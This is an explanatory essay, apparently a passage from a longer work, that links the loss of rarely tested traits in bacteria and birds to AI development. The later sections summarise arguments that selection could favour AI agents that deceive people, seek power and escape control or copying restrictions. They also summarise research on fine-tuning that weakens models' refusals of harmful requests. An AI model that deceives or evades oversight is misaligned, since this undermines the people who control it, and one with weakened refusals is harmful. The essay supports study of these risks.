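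Suppose that in each generation, mutation disables sporulation in a fraction m of the cells that still have the ability. After t generations, the fraction of cells that can sporulate is (1 − m)^t, or about e^(−mt). For this to fall below 1% within 6,000 generations, m must be at least one in 1,300, which is high for a single gene but less so for a trait that mutations in many genes can disable. Selection can remove the ability with far fewer mutations. A non-sporulating mutant that starts as one cell in a million and grows 0.3% faster than its neighbours makes up 99% of the population after about 6,000 generations.

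Maughan and colleagues used simulations and statistical regression to test whether mutation alone could explain the losses. It could in four of the five populations, but in the fifth they found evidence that selection had also contributed. Sporulation could still have slightly reduced fitness in the other four, since weak selection is hard to detect when mutation is enough to explain the losses.

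The cause of a loss can also depend on the bacteria's environment. Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues used the same experimental system in *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* to study growth in minimal medium, a sparse broth in which cells must make most of their own building blocks. All the populations lost the ability to grow in it, and in one environment selection caused the loss.

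Spore-forming bacteria have lost sporulation many times in nature too, usually in places that favour continuous growth. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* points out that even an unused trait takes some energy to maintain. Growing cells rarely switch on their sporulation genes, but they still have to copy the DNA at every division, and selection may favour mutants that have deleted it. Biologists have not settled how much of the natural loss came from this kind of selection and how much from mutations that did no harm while the genes were unused.

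Some laboratory strains show clearer signs of selection. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* examines a relative of *B. subtilis* that military researchers used as a stand-in for biological weapons. Nine of the 38 mutations in its laboratory lineages fell in genes that help control sporulation or the end of growth. Less than 5% of *B. subtilis* genes have a regulatory role, so fewer than two of the 38 would be expected there by chance. Selection probably favored these mutations because sporulation uses a lot of energy and a cell cannot reverse it once it has begun. A mutant that delays sporulation can use up the remaining food, and it loses nothing if fresh food then arrives. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States also found anthrax bacteria that had lost the ability to make spores.

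The harm from such mutations appears when the bacteria leave the laboratory. In *Evolving a plant-beneficial bacterium in soil vs. nutrient-rich liquid culture*, researchers grew the soil bacterium *Priestia megaterium* in rich broth for fewer than 200 generations. The evolved bacteria did much worse than their ancestor in most soils, and some may have been less able to form spores.

### Less sporulation, but not none

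In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when bacteria go hungry often but never for long, which the five populations that never needed spores could not show. They grew four populations of *B. subtilis* in the medium best known for encouraging sporulation. Every 56 hours they moved a thousandth of each culture into fresh medium. The cells stopped growing at least 32 hours before each move, which gave them time to complete their spores, but the food never ran out entirely.

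Spores made up 84.3% of the cells after 56 hours at the first transfer, but 3.0% at the eleventh, about 110 generations later. The main reason seems to be that a spore needs about two hours to germinate in fresh medium, while an ordinary cell can start dividing almost at once. At the ancestor's early growth rate, a two-hour head start produces about seven times as many cells.

Sagarin and colleagues isolated seven strains of the common new type, which formed translucent colonies, and all seven still made some spores. Four of the five mutated strains they sequenced each had a separate mutation in *kinA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps start sporulation. The fifth, which made the fewest spores, had a mutation in *rapA*, a gene for an enzyme that counteracts the signal that starts sporulation. These mutations made cells less likely to start sporulating but did not destroy the machinery for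 building spores.

A less common type with opaque colonies also survived in the cultures, though by the seventh transfer it made up less than 1.5% of colonies on average. The researchers isolated three strains of this type. Two had no mutations relative to the ancestor and still turned about 72% of their cells into spores. They formed spores earlier than the ancestor had and germinated faster, apparently through plasticity. The cultures therefore kept a small number of cells with the original genotype alongside the mutants, much as the finches of Daphne keep two versions of a supergene, but nobody knows how long those cells would persist.

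Sagarin and colleagues suspect that the 56-hour cycle kept sporulation from disappearing. The evolved cultures peaked much higher than the ancestor after 24 hours but then shrank, and by 56 hours they had only 58% as many cells. A population without any spores might have starved before the next transfer. Another explanation they offer is that partial loss is the first stage of complete loss. They are now repeating the experiment with shorter and longer cycles. Earlier work on *B. atrophaeus* suggests that longer cycles could reverse the trend, since cultures transferred only once every 12 to 18 months evolved to make more spores.

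Sporulation disappeared at different speeds in the two *B. subtilis* experiments, but the results are consistent because a trait that organisms keep using without need disappears faster than one they merely carry. Maughan and colleagues used a medium that lacked nutrients needed for sporulation, so a cell with the ability had little chance to waste energy on it. In the newer experiment, cells made spores every 56 hours and spent energy on them each time.

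### How rare can crises be?

Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, turned this into a theory. Their model concerns plasticity that is useful only in a crisis, and it has four quantities:

- N is the number of individuals, which stays constant.
- m is the rate of disabling mutations, per individual and generation.
- s is the reproductive advantage, in ordinary times, of individuals that have lost the trait.
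- θ (theta) is the average number of crises per generation. Each crisis kills every individual without the trait.

They then calculate τ (tau), the average number of generations until a population loses the trait if no crisis ever comes. Most of τ comes from the term 1/(m + s/2), and the rest grows only with the logarithm of N.

A rough argument explains the half and the logarithm. A mutant with advantage s multiplies by about e^s each generation relative to the others, so it takes about (ln N)/s generations to grow from one individual to half the population. Reducing the other half to its last individual takes about as long again. The total is 2(ln N)/s, which is ln N divided by s/2. Raising N a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, lengthens the trait's survival by only about half, because ln N rises from about 14 to 21.

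Each crisis interrupts this process by killing all the mutants, and the survivors start again with the trait intact. Masel and colleagues found that a single population keeps the trait for at least 100 million generations on average if τ is more than 18 times the average gap between crises (τ > 18/θ). This holds when more than one disabling mutation arises per generation (mN > 1) and the average gap between crises is far shorter than N generations (Nθ ≫ 1).

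A factor as large as 18 makes sense if crises come at random, because some gaps are then much longer than average and a single very long gap is enough to lose the trait. The chance that a given gap is more than 18 times the average is e^(−18), or about one in 66 million.

The requirement is much weaker for a set of populations linked by migration. The trait lasts if τ is greater than 1.3/θ, whatever the value of mN, and a modest number of populations is enough. If crises come at random, more than a quarter of the gaps between them are longer than 1.3 times the average, so individual populations may lose the trait quite often. But a population without the trait dies out in its next crisis, and migrants from a population that has kept it can then replace it.

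The table shows how much the cost of the trait matters. It assumes that m is one in 100,000 and approximates τ by 1/(m + s/2) alone. The true τ is several times longer in a large population, so crises could be somewhat rarer than the table suggests. The comparison between rows matters more than the exact figures.

| Advantage of losing the trait (s) | 1/(m + s/2), in generations | Longest average gap, one population | Longest average gap, linked populations |
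|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5,600 | 77,000 |
| 0.0001 | 16,700 | 930 | 12,800 |
| 0.001 | 1,960 | 110 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 11 | 150 |

A selective disadvantage of one part in a thousand shortens the longest safe gap between crises about fiftyfold. The mutation rate, m, sets the limit when the disadvantage, s, is much smaller than m. When s is much larger, halving it nearly doubles the time the trait lasts. This is why it helps bacterial persisters so much that the trait may slow growth by only one part in 100,000. Dormancy in grain is at the other extreme, because a farmer who sows only from the last harvest selects very strongly against it.

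The 56-hour experiment was beyond the bottom row of the table. If the translucent mutants started as one cell in a thousand, they needed an advantage of roughly 16% per generation to reach 98.5% of the population in about 70 generations.

The model assumes that a crisis kills every organism without the trait and none with it. A milder crisis that left some mutants alive would restore the trait less completely, so the population would need crises more often to keep it. The model also fixes s, although the *Bacillus* experiments suggest that how much the trait reduces fitness depends on how often organisms use it when they don't need it.

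### When population size does matter

In *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, King and Masel (2007) asked when selection would favour random switching as a hedge. In an infinite population, this depends on the geometric mean of fitness. In a finite one, a rare environment may occur too seldom for selection to act on it. They measured how strongly selection favours hedging by the ratio R, which is the probability that a gene for switching takes over a population divided by the probability that a gene for not switching does.

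For a population of size N, the approximate conditions are

sN > log R and θN > √R.

The symbol s now means the advantage of *switching in the rare environment*, so a larger s helps the trait, whereas in the earlier model of loss a larger s harms it. θ is the rate at which the population meets the rare environment.

Selection favours hedging by a ratio of 100 only if sN is above about 4.6 and θN is above 10, where N is the number of individuals, s is the advantage of switching in the rare environment, and θ is how often that environment comes per generation. With 1,000 individuals, the advantage must be at least 0.46%, and the rare environment must come at least once every 100 generations. With a million individuals, the advantage can be a thousand times smaller, and once every 100,000 generations is enough. If a trait decides between life and death, its advantage is easily large enough,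 so whether selection favours it this strongly depends on how often crises come.

The two models treat mutation differently, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that population size makes little difference. King and Masel assume that mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everyone or vanishes before another matters. A mutation that is harmless between crises takes roughly N generations to spread to everyone by luck, so in a larger population a crisis is more likely to occur before it has finished spreading. But in the model of loss, new disabling mutations arise all the time, and a larger population produces more of them.

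King and Masel also assume that mutation creates the switching gene as often as it destroys it. That may be reasonable for a simple genetic switch like the one that appeared in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, but it is a poor description of spore formation, which mutations can easily break but will hardly ever rebuild. The theory of Masel and colleagues is therefore the better guide for complicated traits, and it gives little reason to expect that large populations will keep them.

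### Winning the competition and dying out later

In both models, crises remove individuals that lack the trait. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) describes a worse possibility. Selection between crises could favour a weak hedge over a strong one, and a crisis could then kill the whole population.

The simulated population has 1,000 cells, each of form A or form B. The two forms grow equally well. When a cell reproduces, its offspring takes the other form with probability P, which is the only inherited difference between genotypes. At each time step there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills every A cell or every B cell. Then, on average, a tenth of the remaining cells die at random, and the survivors reproduce until there are 1,000 cells again.

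Disasters may also come in runs. After a disaster that kills A cells, the next one kills A cells again with probability t, and B cells otherwise. If t is 0.5, the last disaster does not help predict the next. If t is 0.99, disasters hit the same form about 100 times in a row on average, which takes about 1,000 time steps.

Libby and Ratcliff first ran each genotype alone for 100,000 steps. Genotypes that switched form at least 10% of the time rarely died out, while those that switched 2.5% of the time or less always did. They then ran a fast switcher (P = 1) and a slow switcher (P = 0.01) together. When t was 0.99, the slow switcher won more than 99% of the time, although it was certain to die out later.

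Suppose a disaster has just killed 500 A cells and the two genotypes share the free places equally. In the simplest case, the fast switcher's 250 new cells are all A cells, because their parents are B cells. The next disaster will almost certainly kill A cells again, including all 250 of these. The slow switcher also fills 250 places, but about 247 of its new cells are B cells and survive. After several rounds, the fast switcher is so rare that ordinary deaths eliminate it.

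The slow switcher is now alone, and nearly all its cells are B cells. About 100 cells are replaced at each step, and only about one of the new cells is an A cell. Eventually, a disaster that kills B cells comes soon after one that killed A cells, and no A cells are left to survive it.

Biologists call this outcome *evolutionary suicide*, adaptation that leads a population to extinction. In most known models of it, the population first shrinks, and its small size makes it vulnerable. Here, the population returns to 1,000 cells at the end of every step until the one in which it dies out, so no one could predict the extinction by counting cells.

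The slow switcher wins only if disasters tend to repeat and it can eliminate its rival before disasters kill it. When t was 0.5 or less, the fastest switcher did best both in competition and alone. When t was 0.99, the slow switcher took at least ten times as long to die out alone as to eliminate its rival. But when Libby and Ratcliff cut the background death rate a hundredfold, competition slowed so much that disasters usually killed the slow switcher first, and the fast one won.

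The result also held in simulations where mutation could produce any switching rate between 0.00001 and 1, rather than just two genotypes picked in advance. With t at 0.99, the average rate evolved to about 0.01, and all 1,000 simulated populations died out before the end. With t at 0.5, it evolved to nearly 1, and only six of 1,000 died out. In a version with two alternating environments instead of sudden disasters, the slow switcher again won more often when the environment changed slowly. None of the populations in which it won lasted to the end of the simulation, compared with 98.5% of those in which the fast switcher won.

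The danger would be smaller for many bacteria, whose populations are larger than the model's. A billion cells that switched 1% of the time would almost always include both forms. But a larger population would not be safe if selection then lowered the switching rate further. Cells in the model also get no warning of a change, and Libby and Ratcliff suggest that organisms able to use cues might avoid the danger.

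The long-term growth rate is a poor guide in cases like this. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues cite earlier work in which average growth didn't predict how long a population would last or whether a competitor could invade it, because it ignored swings in population size. A compromise between growth and safety evolved in their own simulations, but not in Libby and Ratcliff's when disasters struck several times in a row.

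### Several populations instead of one

Separate subpopulations can prevent this extinction. Libby and Ratcliff divided the slow switchers into groups that faced disasters independently, and let a few cells migrate between them. A single group always died out, but a population split into two or more groups survived for all 100,000 steps, even when each cell had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of migrating at each step. A group could still die out, but migrants from another soon replaced it. Dividing a population would help very little if the same disaster struck every group at once.

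Migration also changes which genotypes win. With ten groups and frequent disasters, most winning genotypes switched less than 1% of the time when the migration rate was one in 1,000. When the rate was one in 100,000, none of the winners switched that rarely, and the most successful switched about 2% of the time. Frequent migration rescues groups so reliably that selection can favour genotypes that make each group less likely to survive alone, even though the set of groups survives.

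Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014), in *Courting disaster*, found a related effect in larger simulations. Spreading a genotype over many patches where disasters struck independently protected it even if it rarely changed form, so fast switching lost much of its advantage. When the same kind of disaster tended to return to a patch, slow switchers did best at intermediate rates of migration, because they could grow in the form that suited their own patch while a few relatives elsewhere faced different risks.

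Ratcliff and colleagues also charted 22 published cases of hedging by how widely disasters strike and how often they repeat. Plants and animals in the sample usually produce mixed offspring within one generation, and many face risks that affect a whole landscape and differ from year to year, such as unpredictable seasons. Microbes typically switch form about once in 1,000 births, and many face repeated attacks, such as from an immune system that has learned to recognise one version of their surface and keeps killing every cell that has it. The pattern fits the model, but measurements of real disasters are scarce, so the researchers estimated each case's position on the chart from the type of risk and describe the positions as hypotheses.

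### Nesting above the flood

Populations may also fail to evolve protection because individuals can make up for a disaster in other ways. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events*, simulated birds that nest in reeds beside a river. A bird inherits its nest height from its parent, on a scale from 0 at the ground to 1 at the top of the reeds. Higher nests lose more chicks to predators, so a nest at height z succeeds in proportion to 1 − z. A flood reaches height 0.4 and destroys the nests it hits.

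The populations nearly always evolved one of two habits. Some nested on the ground, where nesting success is 1 in an ordinary year and 0 in a flood year. Others nested at a height just above 0.4, where success is about 0.6 every year. If floods come one year in ten and reach every ground nest, ground nesting has the higher arithmetic mean success, 0.9 against 0.6. But if the birds nest only once in their lives, ground nesting has a geometric mean of zero, because the first flood leaves no young. High nesting is then a clear case of conservative bet hedging.

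The outcome changes if floods miss some nests. Suppose a flood comes with probability p each year and destroys a share f of the ground nests. The geometric mean for ground nesting is then (1 − f)^p, and high nesting does better only if this is below 0.6. With a flood every ten years on average, floods would have to destroy more than 99.4% of ground nests. With a flood every four years, the figure is about 87%. The threshold is high because the descendants of a few birds whose nests stayed dry can soon rebuild a large population.

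Birds that nest several times can also make up for a flooded nest themselves. A bird's successes add up over its lifetime before they multiply across generations, so one failed nest does not reduce its total to zero. Biologists call this additive fitness. In Haaland and Botero's simulations, populations with many nesting attempts or small floods evolved to nest on the ground, as they would have without floods. High nesting evolved where floods were frequent and widespread and where birds had few attempts.

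Ignoring floods usually maximized each bird's average success, but it could still drive the population extinct. If every flood reaches all the nests and each of four nesting attempts has one chance in ten of meeting a flood, all four fail in one generation out of 10,000. If each attempt has one chance in four, all four fail in one generation out of 256. Over the 2,000 generations of a simulation, the first population would probably survive and the second would almost certainly die out. Haaland and Botero did find more extinctions as floods became more frequent in populations with more than three attempts.

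Populations with few attempts and rare floods often died out for another reason, the loss of high nesting between floods. When floods came about once in 20 years and reached every low nest, only high nesting was safe. But during the long dry intervals, ground-nesting mutants appeared and replaced the high nesters because they lost fewer chicks to predators. When the next flood came, few or no birds were nesting above it. Selection favoured ground nesting only because the gaps between floods were long, even though the floods always reached the same height.

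Haaland and Botero then changed the climate suddenly after 2,000 generations and followed the populations for another 200. Populations that had evolved to ignore floods were most at risk when floods became more frequent or more widespread. Populations that nested high coped with these changes but were vulnerable to deeper floods. Their nests were just above the highest water their ancestors had experienced, because selection had favoured birds that built a little lower and lost fewer chicks to predators.

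## What AI systems lose when a trait is not tested

Haaland and Botero's simulated birds lost the habit of nesting high because low nests did better whenever the river stayed down. AI systems might lose useful traits in a similar way, since developers also compare candidates mostly in ordinary conditions. As with bacterial spores, the loss depends on whether the trait is a disadvantage in those conditions or merely unused. Developers who choose by score will tend to remove a trait that lowers it, but a trait that doesn't affect the score disappears only if chance or further training damages it.

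### What counts as selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will shape AI systems much as it shapes organisms. He uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to products and ideas. In his example of web browsers, Internet Explorer lost its users, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

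AI systems can spread at different rates for several reasons. A company may train many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Users adapt the released model and share the adaptations that work. Customers keep paying for some products and drop others, and competitors imitate whatever sells. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list what one AI system can pass on to the next, including instructions, stored memories, tools, code and small add-on modules. They want developers of powerful systems to keep lineage records of these so that regulators can ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

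Training differs from selection because it changes a single model, without a population of competitors. A *large language model*, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that should improve the model's score. This can still destroy a trait that the score does not measure, and a company that then picks the best-scoring version has no reason to notice the loss.

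### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to turn out badly for people. A company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks argues that over many rounds, this kind of competition would favour agents that deceive people and seek power.

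Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish systems will follow. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient breeds because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard them as domesticated. They also point out that companies borrow from one another and redesign systems in large steps, whereas textbook natural selection works on small changes that offspring inherit from their parents.

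Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they think AI is harder to breed safely than animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence would make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. It adds that imperfect attempts to stop AI systems from copying themselves would favour the ones that evade those attempts, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

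In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry (2026) replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Boudry also disputes one of the trio's main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests. Both sides think self-replicating AI in the wild would be dangerous and support measures against it, but they disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be.

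Which side is right matters less for insurance-like traits, because domestication may well prevent selfishness but doesn't preserve a trait whose value the breeder never sees. Farmers control how their crops reproduce, and that control removed most of the dormancy from crop seeds.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and "not without risk", but answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That is correct, but the history of breeding is not entirely reassuring. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

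Aviation gives a better reason for optimism. Flying became much safer in a competitive market, which Boudry and Friederich attribute to passengers' demand for safety, regulation and thorough accident investigations. Crashes are rare but widely reported, and an airline with poor security can go bankrupt after one, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. A market can therefore preserve protection against rare events if the events are visible and those responsible bear the losses.

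### Twenty agents and two payment rules

Most of this debate is about what selection might do to AI systems, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Each population had 20 *agents*, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a model receives before it sees a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population answered the same arithmetic question, which required multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

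Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the only charge was 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, agents paid only for length, at one unit per *token* (a word or part of a word). The researchers removed agents whose balance fell below zero.

To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. The language model then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", without any hint about what makes a prompt good. The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory, so they could not plan or cheat. Any change in the population's behaviour had to come from the rewriting or from which prompts survived.

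To separate these two causes, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of largest lineage |
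|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The two markets started from the same point, but very different prompts survived in each. Where errors carried a fine, the surviving prompts contained instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Where tokens carried a charge, one surviving prompt read "You are a silent calculator", and another contained an instruction not to write a single word.

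By the last round, agents in the token market gave a wrong answer nine times out of ten, although the payment rule did not penalise accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out intermediate steps to multiply large numbers reliably, and every step uses tokens. Biologists call two traits *correlated* when they tend to change together because they share a mechanism, as beak size and body size do in finches, so selection on one also changes the other. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets, so it comes from the model and not from the payment rules.

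Accuracy was thus a costly trait in the token market. In the neutral condition, where it was untested but not costly, it rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If the rise is real, the language model's rewriting tends to make prompts more careful, whereas most mutations in a complex trait like spore formation damage it. The fall to 10% in the token market would then be more striking, because selection would have had to overcome that tendency.

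The neutral condition is only a short test of what happens to an unneeded trait. Two of the 20 agents were replaced each round, so the average prompt in the last round had been rewritten only two or three times since the founders, compared with the 6,000 generations of relaxed selection in which *Bacillus subtilis* could lose its ability to form spores.

The neutral condition also guards against reading too much into the other results. Agents in the accuracy market used more tokens at the end than at the start, but not significantly more than agents in the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three changes to selection, but not the increase in token use.

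The token market also eliminated most of the founding lineages. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Prompts may recover from such a loss more easily than finches recover a lost version of a gene, since one rewrite can restore an instruction to show the working. Switching the payment rule halfway through a run would test this.

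The experiment used one model, one kind of task and small populations, and its agents did not trade or communicate. Pilgrim and colleagues chose some of the settings after a pilot. They present the experiment as a demonstration that this kind of selection can happen, and the demonstration is convincing. They note that outside the laboratory, tokens have some cost for most AI systems, and in some fields nobody checks the systems' answers.

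### If errors were expensive only sometimes

The experiment charged agents for their tokens or their errors in every round, so it had no rare crisis comparable to a drought that comes once in ten years. This differs from Lo and Zhao's model of AI lineages, in which helping humans serves as insurance. The experiment's figures can still illustrate how often errors would have to carry a large penalty for accuracy to be a net advantage.

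Suppose agents pay one unit per token in every round, and in some rounds also pay the 500-unit fine for an error. Careful agents write 443 tokens and are wrong 6% of the time, like those at the end of the accuracy market. Quick agents write 160 tokens and are wrong 90% of the time, like those at the end of the token market. Careful agents therefore pay 283 units more per round for tokens. When fines apply, they lose an average of 30 units to them, while quick agents lose 450, a difference of 420. Careful agents come out ahead only if fines apply in more than 283/420 of the rounds, or about two in three.

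A larger fine can make up for rarer enforcement only if agents have enough to pay it. If errors were fined in only one round in a hundred, the fine would have to be about 33,700 units. An agent with 1,000 units would lose all of them and be eliminated whether the fine was 2,000 or 33,700, so the larger fine would have no additional effect on it.

Careful agents would also be unlikely to last until the rare round came. They use 443 tokens an answer and earn 100 units a round, so they lose 343 units each round and go bankrupt in the third. The calculation compares only two kinds of agent, and an agent that found a shorter way to the right answer would need less protection. Still, it shows how a safeguard that uses many tokens can disappear before it is needed, even when the eventual penalty for lacking it is severe.

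### Refusals after harmless training

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Most users never make such a request, so a refusal matters in only a small share of conversations. A harmful request does not hit a whole population at once, as a crisis would, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so a weakness in one is present in all.

Companies often adapt a model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that this could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless and commonly used, and nobody was trying to remove the refusals.

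*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that gave unsafe answers to almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, some gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of these requests. In a comparison model, the same amount of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. A company that checked only its model's knowledge could therefore miss most of the damage. Choosing the 100 examples at random did about as much harm as choosing those that conflicted most with the model's safety training, so a few bad examples cannot explain all of the damage.

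However, a larger comparison by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that the kind of training example matters. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and counted how often each complied with harmful requests. In 84 versions, compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. Most of the damage came from collections of general instructions or programming tasks paired with helpful answers. One such collection, Alpaca, was used to train 21 versions of the seven main models and weakened refusals in all of them. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but in one model the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

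To investigate what the models had lost, Cao and colleagues fitted a *probe*, a simple statistical formula, to each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

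The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the model began its answer. By then, the gap between the probe's readings for harmful and harmless requests, measured against their spread, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals. In the others it was still 87%. The models with weakened refusals still detected harmful requests, but this had less effect on what they did next.

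Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They measured how sensitive a model's refusals were to small changes in different parts of its network. After fine-tuning, sensitivity to changes in one component of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. The model still had an internal signal for refusing, but the signal for complying had become stronger.

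Refusals should be easy to restore if the model can still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples are enough. Making the model start its answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers, even without changing the weights. The *Bacillus* strains with *kinA* mutations were similar, in that they could still build spores.

Refusals seem to have gone untested in these cases, rather than to have hurt performance on the new task. If they had hurt it, a method that protected them should lower the task score. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal patterns behind refusals. Models trained with it on school mathematics kept most of their refusals and still had competitive mathematics scores. The paper also reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,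 whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no effect in that model. Differences in how the two teams trained it may explain the disagreement.

The damage is also partly systematic. In the general instruction collections, a request is nearly always followed by a helpful answer, so training on them strengthens the habit of starting to help. This resembles the correlated traits in the market experiment more than the slow build-up of mutations in unused genes. Cao and colleagues have some evidence for both kinds of damage. They fitted another probe to the length of the request, a property unrelated to harm, and its readings just before the answer also became less distinct in every fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning disturbs more than the harm signal at that point. But the harm probe's readings lost more distinctness than the length probe's in the versions where refusals weakened, and less in the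 versions where they did not.

### Models that tie on the test

Chance also affected Cao and colleagues' results. They trained each model on each collection three times, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The three versions typically differed by about 5 percentage points in harmful compliance, but in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and collection, only some of the three versions crossed the ten-point threshold for weakened refusals.

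In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models in the same way except for the random seed. The models in a group did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed in stress tests, such as recognising distorted photographs or reading eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* because the training and the usual test together did not determine how a model would behave in new conditions.

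The test did not measure how well these models cope with stress. Robust and fragile models scored the same, so the test showed no drawback to robustness. If one version in four is robust and all of them tie, a developer who picks at random has a one-in-four chance of keeping a robust one. Adding a stress test would solve this problem without lowering the ordinary score. In the token market, by contrast, testing for accuracy would only reveal the errors, and someone would have to pay for more tokens to correct them.

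### Better first answers, fewer kinds of answer

A model can also lose variety in how it approaches problems. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so training on these tasks needs no human judge.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training, using a measure called *pass@k*. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

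pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem shows roughly which problems it can solve at all. Yue and colleagues found that training raised models' ordinary single-attempt scores but reduced the range of problems they could solve in many attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' successful lines of reasoning, as well as some that the trained models no longer used.

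An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the single-attempt score here, so anyone who looked only at that score would choose the trained model. But the trained model can no longer solve problem B, which the model could solve before training if given enough attempts.

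The probabilities of all the answers a model might give add up to one, so making the usual successful approach more likely makes the others less likely. When single attempts determine the reward, an unusual approach that fails on most problems lowers the model's average score, even if it is the only one that works on a few. Variety therefore loosely resembles diversified bet hedging, although 256 attempts at one problem are not 256 generations, and a failed attempt does not eliminate the model.

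Very large values of k also call for some caution, because more attempts give a model more chances to guess the answer. If a problem has a short numerical answer and one guess in a hundred is right, 256 guesses will include the right one 92% of the time. A high pass@256 before training may therefore reflect some luck as well as useful variety.

Later work shows that this narrowing is avoidable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approaches reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

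The teacher supplied approaches from outside, so this result does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning preserves variety. Breeders similarly restore dormancy by crossing one country's wheat with another's, which they can do because they know their own wheat lacks it. The developers of the new method knew where to add guidance because they had measured more than the first attempt.

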